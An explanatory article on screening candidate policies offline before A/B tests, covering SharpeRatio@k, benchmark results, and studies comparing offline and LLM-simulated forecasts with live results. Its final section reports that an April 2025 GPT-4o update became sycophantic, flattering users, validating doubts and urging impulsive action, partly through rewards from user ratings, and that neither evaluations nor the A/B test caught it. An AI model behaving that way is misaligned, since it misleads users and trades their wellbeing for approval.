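| Value of the current policy | Cautious shortlist (11, 10, 9) | Risky shortlist (18, 10, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 15 | −4.9 | 0.5 |

When the current policy is poor, both shortlists contain a large improvement, but testing the cautious one doesn't expose anyone to a policy worth 2. Only the risky shortlist contains an improvement if the current policy is worth 15.

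In that last case, users in the candidate arms would be 5 points worse off on average with either shortlist. The risky shortlist scores higher because its best policy would gain 3 points after deployment. A cautious organisation might prefer not to run a test, but SharpeRatio@k doesn't score that option.

### The benchmark

Kiyohara and colleagues then compared five estimators on seven simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, they prepared 24 policies by combining two learning algorithms, three neural networks and four levels of random noise, and drew ten of them as candidates. Each estimator scored the candidates using 10,000 logged trajectories. They ran each task with ten random seeds, for a total of 70 trials.

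The estimators were the direct method, per-decision importance sampling, doubly robust estimation, marginal importance sampling and a doubly robust version of marginal importance sampling. The conditions favored per-decision importance sampling, because the old policy's exact probabilities were available and the team shortened several tasks to avoid extreme weights. For example, the hopping robot ran for at most 30 steps instead of the usual 1,000.

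The table shows in how many of the ten trials per task SharpeRatio@5 and each accuracy measure disagreed about the best estimator.

| Task | Rank correlation | Squared error | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| InvertedPendulum | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| CartPole | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| MountainCar | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total of 70 | 36 | 42 | 59 |

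The best estimator by regret@1 differed from the best by SharpeRatio@5 in 59 of 70 trials. Picking one of the five estimators at random for each measure would produce about 56 disagreements, so regret@1 was no better than chance at predicting which estimator scored best on SharpeRatio@5. But the two measures differ in shortlist size (one candidate versus five) as well as in the risk term, so regret@5 would have been a better test of how much the risk term matters. Estimators that pick the same top candidate also tie on regret@1, which may have added to the disagreements.

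The 70 trials are not independent either. In several tasks, a measure disagreed in nearly every trial or nearly none. In CartPole, for example, rank correlation disagreed every time and squared error only once. Seven tasks is a small sample for predicting how often the measures would disagree on other tasks.

To judge which measure is right when they disagree, Kiyohara and colleagues looked at the shortlists themselves, mainly in MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill. Marginal importance sampling scored best on squared error and regret, but its shortlists were the worst of the five estimators' once k exceeded 3. The direct method scored best on rank correlation and SharpeRatio@7, while per-decision importance sampling scored best on SharpeRatio@4. Per-decision importance sampling also had a better rank correlation than the marginal doubly robust estimator. Yet it was close to the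 worst for k above 5, while the marginal doubly robust estimator kept a poor policy off the shortlist until k reached 8 or 9.

In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-jointed chain, marginal importance sampling ranked the candidates almost perfectly but badly overrated one of the worst. This estimator still scored best on the accuracy measures. At k = 4 and above, the direct method and the marginal doubly robust estimator, which were safer, scored higher on SharpeRatio@k.

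A shortlist of similarly poor policies can have as small a spread as one of similarly good policies, and only the numerator of SharpeRatio@k distinguishes them. On Hopper, the direct method and marginal importance sampling had nearly identical standard deviations, both among the lowest of the five estimators. Marginal importance sampling had the best SharpeRatio@k because it consistently picked good policies, and the direct method had the worst because it overrated poor ones.

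These cases are a good reason to measure more than accuracy, but they are weaker evidence for this particular ratio, because the worst value on each shortlist would have revealed the same dangerous choices in MountainCar and Acrobot. The benchmark also doesn't identify a generally safe estimator. The best one varied between tasks, and the more sophisticated doubly robust methods did not consistently outperform the simpler ones.

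### The advice to test at least four policies

SharpeRatio@k gave fairly consistent results for k of 4 or more, except in CartPole and MountainCar. For k of 3 or less, the results could differ drastically because the standard deviation fluctuated so much. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least four policies online.

The instability is easy to see at k = 2, where the standard deviation is half the gap between the two policies and the score is

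2 × (best@2 − J₀) / gap.

If the current policy is worth 9, a shortlist of two policies worth 10.0 and 9.9 has a ratio of 20, while a shortlist of two worth 10.0 and 9.0 has a ratio of 2. The best policy in each shortlist offers the same gain, and no policy in either is worse than the current one. With k = 1, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined.

The stability at larger k comes partly from the small pool. There are only eleven policies, ten candidates plus the current one, so any two shortlists of seven share at least three policies, and at k = 11 all shortlists are the same. Kiyohara and colleagues attribute the consistency mainly to this convergence. In a shop with 200 candidates, a shortlist of four is only 2% of the pool, so two screens could easily produce shortlists with no policies in common.

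The advice therefore concerns the reliability of the measurement, not the safety of users. With the earlier 5% risk per policy, testing four policies instead of two raises the chance of exposing users to at least one unsafe policy from 10% to 19%. A steadier SharpeRatio@k isn't a good reason to test four, but an organisation may have other reasons, such as a better chance of finding a winner.

### A better shortlist can score lower

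SharpeRatio@k can also prefer the worse of two shortlists. In this invented example the current policy is worth 9:

| Shortlist | Best gain | Standard deviation | SharpeRatio@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 10 | 11 | 4.71 | 2.3 |
| 11, 10, 10 | 2 | 0.47 | 4.2 |

Each policy in the first shortlist is at least as good as its counterpart in the second. Neither test gives anyone a policy worse than the current one, and the first shortlist offers more than five times the gain. It still scores little more than half as much as the second, because its excellent policy counts as risk. Including the current policy as a fourth member narrows the gap, but the first shortlist still scores lower, at 2.4 against 2.8.

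A little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose all the policies on the shortlist except the best have the same value. Let c be how far that value lies above the current policy's, and x how far the best policy lies above the others. The best gain is then x + c and the standard deviation is x√(k − 1) / k, so

SharpeRatio@k = (k / √(k − 1)) × (1 + c/x).

If c is positive, a larger x lowers the score. For k = 3, the score falls towards 2.1 as the improvement grows. If c is negative, meaning the other policies are worse than the current one, a larger x raises the score, as it should.

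More generally, if the other policies on the shortlist are on average worse than the current one, a better winner always raises the score. Most candidates in a mature product are worse than the current policy, so a weak screen may seldom produce a shortlist where a better winner fails to raise the score. This problem is more likely with a good screen, because it fills the shortlist with policies that are better than the current one.

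The ratio can also favour a shortlist with a harmful policy over one without. Suppose again that the current policy is worth 9. A shortlist of nine policies worth 19 and one worth 4 scores 2.2, while a shortlist of five worth 19 and five worth 9 scores 2.0. Preferring the first is defensible because it is better for the average user, but it would be the wrong choice for an organisation that must not show anyone a policy worth 4.

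Subtracting the losses from the gains avoids the problem with the better winner. The shop could take the gain from its best tested rule, about 4,000 kept purchases a month, and subtract the 210 it loses during the test. It would have to decide how many months to count and whether later customers' gains can make up for earlier customers' losses. An organisation that rejects this trade-off can report the two figures separately.

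### Noise and unknown values

SharpeRatio@k assumes that the A/B test finds the best policy on the shortlist. The shop's shortlist has a best true gain of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so its score is 0.47. Rule 41 has the gain of 0.20, but the shop deployed rule 120.

With 20,000 visitors per arm, rule 41 had only about a 71% chance of getting the highest result. If the shop always deployed the top scorer, its expected gain would be about 0.14. A more realistic numerator would be the sum of each policy's true value times its chance of winning, minus J₀. It would depend on the number of users as well as on k.

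*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that an A/B test can choose the wrong algorithm more often than an offline evaluation does. Offline methods score all the candidates on the same data, so their errors tend to be correlated and partly cancel when the candidates are compared. The arms of an A/B test contain different users, so random differences between them don't cancel in this way. Konishi designed an estimator that creates a similar correlation between the arms. On real data, it matched the error rate of existing methods with half as many A/B test observations.

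The true values are another difficulty. Researchers know them in a simulation, but an organisation has only estimates, and putting estimates into the formula can give very different scores. For the shop's shortlist of five:

| Values used | Best gain | Standard deviation | SharpeRatio@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline scores | 0.90 | 0.14 | 6.4 |
| A/B test results | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| True values | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

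The offline scores make the shortlist look excellent because the screen wrongly rated rule 88 highest and placed all five rules too close together, which are the errors the measure should detect. The A/B test shows the spread but doubles the gain, because chance raised rule 120's result and lowered the control group's. The shop therefore can't rely on SharpeRatio@k to identify a risky shortlist before a test. The measure is more useful for choosing an estimator in a simulation, or for reviewing many past shortlists with allowance for chance.

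For such a review, SharpeRatio@k has one advantage over the accuracy measures. It needs only the true values of the current policy and the shortlisted policies, all of which were in the A/B test. The accuracy measures also need the true values of rejected candidates, so the shop could not calculate its regret because it never tested rule 17.

The name "SharpeRatio@k" doesn't always refer to the same quantity. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* uses it for a policy's estimated value divided by the standard deviation of that estimate across random seeds. This measures how repeatable an estimate is, so an estimator that overrated the same terrible policy every time could score well. The six estimators in the benchmark all scored between 11.0 and 11.9.

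### Measures that answer one question each

*SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) describes the software library, which also calculates simpler statistics of a shortlist. The table gives these statistics for the shop's five rules, calculated from the true values.

| Measure | Question it answers | Shop's shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| best@5 | How good is the best policy the test could find? | 4.20 |
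| regret@5 | How much value did the screen put out of reach? | 0.20 |
| worst@5 | How bad is the worst policy that users will get? | 3.00 |
| mean@5 | How good is the average candidate arm? | 3.83 |
| std@5 | How much do the tested policies differ? | 0.42 |
| Safety violation rate@5 | What share of the tested policies is below a set floor? | 40% with a floor of 4.00, 20% with a floor of 3.50 |
| SharpeRatio@5 | How large is the best gain compared with the spread? | 0.47 |

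Reporting best@k and worst@k together would have shown which shortlist was better in the earlier comparison. The shortlist with policies worth 20, 10 and 10 has a better best policy than the one with policies worth 11, 10 and 10, and their worst policies are equally good.

The *safety violation rate@k* is the closest of these to what most people mean by risk, but it depends on the floor. If the floor is the current policy's value of 4.00, rule 120 at 3.95 and rule 88 at 3.00 both count as violations. If the floor is 3.50, only rule 88 counts. To set the floor, an organisation has to decide in advance which policies it would refuse to show to anyone.

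The rate also ignores the size of violations, and adding safe policies can lower it. If the shop added five safe rules to its test and gave each one 20,000 new visitors, the rate for a floor of 3.50 would fall from 20% to 10%, but 20,000 people would still get rule 88. Where even one violation is too many, the better measure is the chance that a shortlist contains at least one. Researchers can estimate this chance by running the screen on many simulated logs.

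SCOPE-RL also reports two error rates that relate directly to the odds chain. The *type I error rate* is the share of policies truly below the floor that the estimator scores at or above it. The *type II error rate* is the share of policies truly at or above the floor that the estimator scores below it. If the floor is the current policy's value and every candidate scored at or above it goes to the A/B test, a screen that passes 10% of bad candidates and 70% of good ones has a type I error rate of 10% and a type II error rate of 30%. These rates describe a screen with a pass mark, whereas a screen that always sends its top five candidates may include some it scored below the floor.

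*Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) describes another measure, *top-k precision*, which is the share of the k truly best policies that appear in the top k places of the estimated ranking. It is useful when an organisation wants several good policies instead of one. But a shortlisted policy that only just falls outside the true top k lowers the score as much as a disastrous one.

All the measures so far summarise a policy by its average reward, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose one chatbot earns a reward of 7 in every conversation, and another earns 8 in 95% of conversations and −12 in the rest. Both have a policy value of 7, so swapping one for the other would change nothing in the table above.

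The chatbots differ in their *tail average*, also known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward in the worst share α of cases. With α at 5%, they score 7 and −12. (The integral printed in the SCOPE-RL paper must be divided by α to give this average.) The library can estimate tail averages from logged data and calculate best@k, worst@k and the other statistics on them instead of on J. Unlike worst@k calculated on J, the worst tail average on a shortlist measures how badly the unluckiest users of any tested policy would fare.

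## How well do offline screens predict A/B test results in practice?

Organisations rarely know a candidate's true value, so they check an offline screen by running the same candidates in an A/B test and comparing the results. Published comparisons range from close agreement to opposite rankings of the candidates. Much of this variation comes from what the screen and the test each measured and which candidates were compared.

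### Early reports of disagreement

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) tested news recommenders on swissinfo.ch. According to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), their offline evaluation significantly underestimated their proposed method, Context Trees. A team that trusted the offline score might have dropped the method.

*Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports a larger gap between offline and online results. Recommending papers by the terms they contained looked five to fifteen times as effective offline as recommending them by their citations, depending on the metric, but was only slightly better with real users. A third method, based on a general stereotype of the user, did so badly offline that nobody would have considered it further, yet its click rate was not much lower than the others'.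 The paper concludes that researchers should abandon offline evaluations of this kind unless someone shows that they have value of their own.

These evaluations typically counted a recommendation as correct only if the records showed the user had chosen that item. Recommending a good item the user had never come across therefore counted as a mistake.

Other early results showed closer agreement between offline and online tests. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) cites work by Rossetti and colleagues that found similar offline and online rankings, with some exceptions. In *Evaluating Sequential Recommendations in the Wild*, Klimashevskaia, Alvsvåg and colleagues cite three studies that found agreement and seven that did not. This is not a systematic count, and surprising disagreements may be easier to publish. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also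 quote Netflix researchers, who did not find offline experiments "as highly predictive of A/B test outcomes as we would like".

### Twelve systems at Spotify

Gruson and colleagues tested whether better estimators would help. They ran 12 playlist recommenders online, with about 1% of users in each arm, and measured how often a listener who saw a playlist streamed it for at least 30 seconds. Each arm had at least 43 million observations, enough to find statistically significant differences between 65 of the 66 pairs of systems. The best system's streaming rate was 56% above the baseline's.

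They then scored the same 12 systems offline with importance sampling, a capped version, and a capped and normalised version. Most of the scores came from a log of 1.34 million records. Plain importance sampling used a separate log of 6,285 sessions in which Spotify had shuffled the playlists at random. *Kendall's τ* is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last two columns below combine the offline rankings with the online results.

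| Offline estimate | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Online ranks of the offline top three | Their average gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 100 | 0.33 | 67% | 9, 3, 2 | 45% |
| Importance sampling, shuffled log | 0.39 | 70% | 6, 2, 5 | 46% |
| Capped at 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 71% | 9, 3, 2 | 45% |
| Normalised, capped at 100,000 | 0.64 | 82% | 2, 1, 5 | 50% |

Only the correlation of 0.64 was statistically significant, but the other three estimates would still have produced usable shortlists. The top three systems under each of them included the second-best system, whose streaming rate was only 4% below the best one's. Three systems picked at random would have gained 38% on average.

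The estimate with a cap of 100 was the most misleading because it looked precise. Its error bars were narrow, and nearly every pair of systems differed significantly, but it ranked the ninth-best system first. The normalised estimate had much wider error bars, which left seven possible candidates for first place, including the true top five.

To decide what to test online, Gruson and colleagues simulated 100,000 offline evaluations. They drew each set of scores from a normal distribution that preserved the correlations between the systems' errors, then counted how often each system came first. Without normalisation, the truly best system had at most a 1% chance of coming first at any cap. With normalisation and a cap of at least 1, the second-best system was the most likely to come first. Once the cap exceeded 10,000, the best system gained some chance of coming first, as did the systems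 that were truly fifth and seventh. The true third-best system seldom ranked in the top three.

Gruson and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation can identify the best candidates for online testing with high probability. This is fair for the top two systems under the best settings, but they knew the online results when they judged which settings were best. A team that had to choose an estimator and a cap in advance could have gotten the results in any row of the table.

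The simulated probabilities also account only for random error, so bias can make them far too extreme. The simulated probability that the best training data was the production log reweighted to remove its bias was 97%, and the probability that it was the shuffled log was 0.01%. Online, the four systems trained on shuffled data gained 43% on average and the six trained on reweighted data gained 39%, although the single best system was trained on reweighted data.

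Offline scores also predicted the size of the gains poorly. The normalised estimate put the second-best system at 2.7 times the baseline, when it was actually 1.5 times. Because every other system beat the baseline by at least 17%, the study couldn't show whether any of these screens would have rejected a harmful candidate.

### The answer depends on the online metric

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) looked for offline metrics that track online results at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one recommender that could shift its emphasis between items people would click and items they would order. For two weeks in 2024, they served each of five settings to a fifth of users, with about 5.3 million impressions per setting.

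They used two offline metrics. *Recall@20* is how often the item a user clicked next was among the model's top 20. *Order density* is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that led to an order.

| Offline metric | Online result | Change online when the offline metric rises 1% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click rate | +0.90% | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% | 0.33 to 2.19 |
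| Recall@20 × order density | Units sold | +0.76% | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A screen based on Recall@20 would therefore tend to rank these five settings correctly for clicks but in reverse order for orders per click. Settings with higher recall and lower order density sold more units overall.

All five settings are points on a single trade-off within one model. Any metric that changed steadily along that trade-off would have correlated, positively or negatively, with all three online results, so the experiment is weak evidence that these metrics matter. It also doesn't show that Recall@20 would correctly rank two different kinds of recommender.

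Klimashevskaia and colleagues compared two kinds of model at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, whose streaming service recommends three titles when a film or series ends. The existing model used *matrix factorisation*, which infers a viewer's general tastes from what similar viewers watched. The new model was a hybrid that relied mostly on what people tend to watch right after the title that just finished.

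The offline test used a million viewing sequences and measured *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives 1 point if the title the viewer watched next was ranked first, 1/2 if it was second and 1/3 if it was third. The A/B test collected data for ten days in May 2024. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

| Measure | Matrix factorisation | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Offline mean reciprocal rank, top three | 0.005 | 0.202 |
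| Clicks per 1,000 impressions | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Clicks that led to watching at least half the title | 24.2% | 26.7% |
| Half-watched titles per 1,000 impressions | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The hybrid scored about 41 times as high offline but received 5% fewer clicks. The people who clicked watched more, and the company cares mainly about viewing time, so it would have been satisfied with the model its offline test favoured. If it had cared about clicks instead, the same test would have led it to choose the wrong model.

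Klimashevskaia and colleagues emphasise the 10% rise in half-watched titles per click, but the rise per impression is only about 5%. With roughly 450,000 impressions for matrix factorisation and 400,000 for the hybrid, a 5% rise is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The differences in clicks and in viewing per click are larger than chance would usually produce.

The offline gap was so large partly because the 25 most popular titles account for more than half of all viewing, and the hybrid tends to recommend popular titles. The offline test scored it on how well it predicted what people had watched. Some people would have found those titles without help, so recommending the titles to them adds little.

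### Screens built on language models

A language model can evaluate candidates that don't appear in any log, such as a new page design. Researchers usually check this kind of screen on finished A/B tests by hiding the results and asking the model to predict them.

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon gave a language model 935 customer profiles built from real shopping behaviour. The model rated both versions of a design from 1 to 10 as each customer, and the average difference between the ratings was its forecast. The forecasts got the direction of the effect right in 15 of 20 tests on click rates and 16 of 20 on subscriptions. They also cite an earlier system, SimAB, which was right in 67% of 47 tests.

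The 40 Amazon tests were easier to predict than a normal set because the team had removed about 50 others with ambiguous results. If the model had been right on half of those, its overall accuracy would have been about 62%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded, and the model was right only 40% to 45% of the time when it rated each version separately. The team chose the best wording using the same 40 tests. Using a larger model did not clearly help, since the largest of the three they tried was right at most 75% of the time, the same as the smallest.

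Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, explain why such percentages can be hard to interpret. Their simulated customers correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of 67 past marketing tests. Predicting a positive effect every time would have been right 57% of the time. Rerunning the same A/B tests would have given the original direction only 69% of the time, because most of the effects were small compared with the noise.

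That last figure also implies that even someone who knew every true effect would have matched only between 69% and 81% of the measured directions. If each test shows the true direction with the same probability q, two runs of it agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.69 gives q = 0.81. If some tests are noisier than others, the average q is lower, but never below 0.69.

A score of 70% could therefore be close to the best possible, or it could mean very little. The simulator tended to predict positive effects and most of the past effects were positive, so it could have agreed with some of the tests without any insight into them. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement isn't clear evidence of predictive skill. The simulator also greatly exaggerated the size of effects. When they turned its forecasts into decisions to launch, reject or wait, it matched the historical decision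 41% of the time, where guessing would have matched 33%. Calibrating it on customers' earlier behaviour cut its squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. But for a yes-or-no outcome such as a click, this sort of correction shrinks the predicted effect without changing its direction.

Squoosh AI reports much higher accuracy for its own product. In *Squoosh Bench*, Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026) used a model trained on people's web browsing records to simulate 1,000 shoppers on each version of a page. The model predicted whether the original would win, the new variant would win or the test would be inconclusive, and it was right in 84% of 318 past tests. Three general-purpose models scored between 51% and 62%, and always predicting a win for the variant would have scored 43%. Of the 126 variants the Squoosh model predicted would win, 118 had won.

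Agreement of 84% across the 318 tests is surprisingly high given how noisy A/B tests are. If a result is only just significant and the measured effect is exactly right, a repeat of the test would be significant only half the time. Most of the tests would therefore need to have had very clear results, unless the model had some other source of information about them.

The variants also won unusually often, in 43% of tests, compared with the success rates of 8% to 33% that Kohavi and colleagues collected from large companies. The model favoured 86% of the winners and 4.4% of the other variants. At those rates, if 10% of a company's variants were winners, about 68% of the variants the model favoured would win, down from 94% in these tests.

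*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called ContextSim to predict how many pages people would visit under each recommendation strategy in 55 past tests on a food platform. ContextSim gives each artificial user a daily schedule, a location and a reason for opening the app. Its predictions had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of the rival simulators, but this correlation does not measure how often ContextSim would have picked the right winner.

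They also used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. The share of items that users viewed rose from 52% to 59%, compared with 54% for settings chosen with a standard offline accuracy metric. This is more convincing than predicting the results of finished tests, because the live results did not exist when they chose the settings, but they tested only one choice per method.

Some screens use a language model to judge the proposal itself, without simulating users. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a model score proposed recommendation strategies for the video company Kuaishou on qualities such as technical correctness, feasibility and strength of evidence. The correctness score predicted online results best, with a correlation of 0.742 and an AUC of 0.882. The AUC means that a randomly chosen strategy that improved the main metric had an 88% chance of scoring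 higher than a randomly chosen one that made it worse. It is not the share of strategies whose direction the judge would get right, which depends on where a team sets the pass mark. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many strategies these figures are based on, so the margin of error is unclear.

Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2026), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, asked language models which of two recommended lists a user would prefer, and used the answers to rank six recommenders. They compared this ranking only with scores calculated from logged data, so the study doesn't test whether the method predicts the direction of an online effect. Kendall's τ was 0, 0.4 or 0.4, depending on how much the score rewarded accuracy or variety. Two off-policy estimators reached 0.8 and 1.0 when the score rewarded accuracy, but fell to −0.4 and −0.2 when it rewarded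 variety. The language model's ranking was also more stable with 30 recommenders, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. Bonin and colleagues say that a live test is needed before anyone can rely on this method in place of real users' preferences.

### Could the models have known the results?

A model may appear to predict the result of a finished test because its training data contained the answer. This can happen even when the results are kept private. Companies deploy the winning page and delete the losing one, so training data collected from the web afterwards may include only the winner.

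The risk differs between these studies. Pasula and colleagues hid the results and did not tell the model which page was the original, but they say they don't know how much the tested websites overlap with its training data. The Amazon tests were private, and a short-lived marketing banner is less likely than a permanent page to be in a model's training data. Bougie and colleagues gave each simulated user only information from before the test. Jiang and colleagues let their system use only earlier experiments when it wrote a strategy. That rule keeps later results out of new strategies, but the scores would still be unreliable if the judge read descriptions of old strategies that included their results.

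A team can avoid the problem by recording its forecasts before the A/B test begins.

### Past tests include only the survivors

Most candidates in a company's past A/B tests had already passed a screen or a review. This usually makes a screen look less accurate than it is, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*.

In the continuous model used earlier, a candidate's true value is r times its offline score plus unrelated variation with variance 1 − r². Choosing candidates with high scores leaves that variation unchanged but makes the scores more alike. If their standard deviation falls from 1 to u, the correlation among the survivors is

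ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

| Correlation among all candidates | Among the top 50% | Among the top 20% | Among the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

If a company had tested only the top 5%, a very good screen with a correlation of 0.8 would therefore show a correlation of just 0.44 in the company's records. Noise in the A/B tests lowers the correlation further. If the test error varies as much as the survivors' true values do, the correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.31. A manager who saw 0.31 might scrap a screen that works well.

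The Spotify data shows the effect, though unevenly. If Gruson and colleagues had tested only the nine systems with the highest normalised scores, Kendall's τ would have been 0.39 instead of 0.64. With only the top six, it would have been 0.60, which shows how unstable these figures are with so few candidates.

A company could reverse the formula to estimate the correlation among all its candidates, but this assumes the screen works the same way for rejected candidates as for accepted ones. It often doesn't, as with the shop's rule 17. If a company tests only what its screen accepts, every winner it finds will have passed the screen, so the screen will seem to have rejected no winners.

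The Squoosh data includes some variants that the model would have rejected, because the companies tested them without using its predictions. The model did not favour 19 of the 137 winners (14%), and it had predicted an inconclusive result for 13 of those 19. The true share of missed winners could be higher or lower, because the companies had already dropped other ideas before testing.

Other kinds of selection make a screen look better. Removing ambiguous tests, as Benomar and colleagues did, leaves the cases that are easiest to predict. Including a few very bad candidates also raises the correlation, because any reasonable screen will rank them last. In the Spotify study, all four estimates put the baseline last. Without the baseline, the lowest τ in the table falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

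### A good average can hide a terrible candidate

Suppose the shop's screen put the worst of the 200 rules first and ranked the other 199 in the correct order. The rank correlation would be 0.97. If 20 of the rules were good and 180 were bad, the AUC would be 0.994. Both figures are far better than the ones from Spotify and Kuaishou, yet the shop would show its worst rule to thousands of visitors.

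In practice, offline screens sometimes favour poor candidates. Two of the Spotify estimates ranked the ninth-best of 12 systems first, and the first choice of Meta's email screen finished 43rd of 50. Four of the 126 variants that the Squoosh model favoured, about 3%, had lost to the original. If each favoured variant independently carries that risk, a shortlist of five has about a 15% chance of including at least one that makes the page worse.

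None of this shows how bad the losing variants were, because a percentage of correct predictions counts a loss of 0.1% the same as a loss of 20%. Benomar and colleagues also had simulated customers compare books, jokes and films that real people had rated, and the simulator made fewer mistakes when the true difference was larger. This is some evidence that a very bad candidate should be easier to spot than a slightly bad one.

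Bonin and colleagues report the opposite pattern. The correlation between the size of the difference and their judge's correctness was between −0.50 and −0.69. Taken literally, this means the judge erred more often when the difference was larger. They interpret the correlation as a sign of a reliable judge, but such errors would be the worst kind for a screen. The averages also don't account for candidates with flaws the screen can't detect, such as a page that looks attractive but fails on some phones.

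### When agreement is high

To predict an A/B test result, an offline score has to measure something close to it. Recall@20 measures how well a model predicts which items users will click, and it tracked OTTO's click rate closely. TV 2's offline test measured how well a model predicted what people watched next, and its scores predicted viewing better than they predicted clicks.

Agreement also improves when the log contains evidence about what the candidates would do. Spotify's production systems chose from only about 200 playlists and sometimes picked at random. Gruson and colleagues say the small number of playlists may have made their online results easier to predict. They also assumed that a playlist's appeal doesn't depend on the playlists around it, which they suggest may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

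Candidates are easier to rank when the differences between them are large. The 12 Spotify systems differed by up to 56%, so a screen could make sizeable errors and still rank most pairs correctly. The marketing tests that Hut and Masoero used had mostly small effects, and even a second A/B test often disagreed with the first.

Offline screens rank similar candidates more reliably than different kinds of candidates, provided they aren't nearly tied, because the screen tends to make the same error about all of them. The five OTTO settings, for example, came from one model. The largest exaggerations came from comparing methods that work differently, such as those based on terms with those based on citations, or those based on general taste with those based on the last title watched. In those cases the log can favour one method for reasons that have little to do with what users would prefer.

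Offline screens often predict A/B test results least well for mature products. The remaining gains may be well below 1%, the candidates have already passed one or more reviews, and the ideas most likely to bring a large improvement are the ones least like anything in the logged data.

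## What happens when the screen and the A/B test miss the same harm?

When a bad candidate passes the screen, the A/B test can stop it only if the test measures whatever makes it bad. If neither stage measures the harm, the candidate looks safe in both. If users also like the behaviour that causes the harm, it may even look like the best candidate. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made its chatbot ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

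### The GPT-4o update

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI selected the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then A/B tested them with some users. One version, which employees came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

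OpenAI also had Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, try HH before release. The team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI says the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

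HH was a false winner even though users in the test really did prefer it, whereas rule 120 in the shop example won by luck. A larger A/B test with the same metrics would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong choice.

### Why neither stage stopped it

OpenAI says its offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the evaluations it used for releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as people seeking help with an attack, so a chatbot that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass all of them.

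Sycophancy was a known problem. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, already ruled out flattering users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites OpenAI's lack of such a test as a sign that it released the update prematurely.

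OpenAI had also tested the parts of the update separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. They included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also evaluated the combined model, but did not test it for sycophancy.

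The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people used ChatGPT. All of these can improve when a chatbot becomes more agreeable. Part of the model's training had already pushed it towards responses that users rate highly, so the test was a poor second check.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes the same pattern in GPT-4o more generally. OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. The article reports that early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily use rose enough that one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the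 model unsafe.

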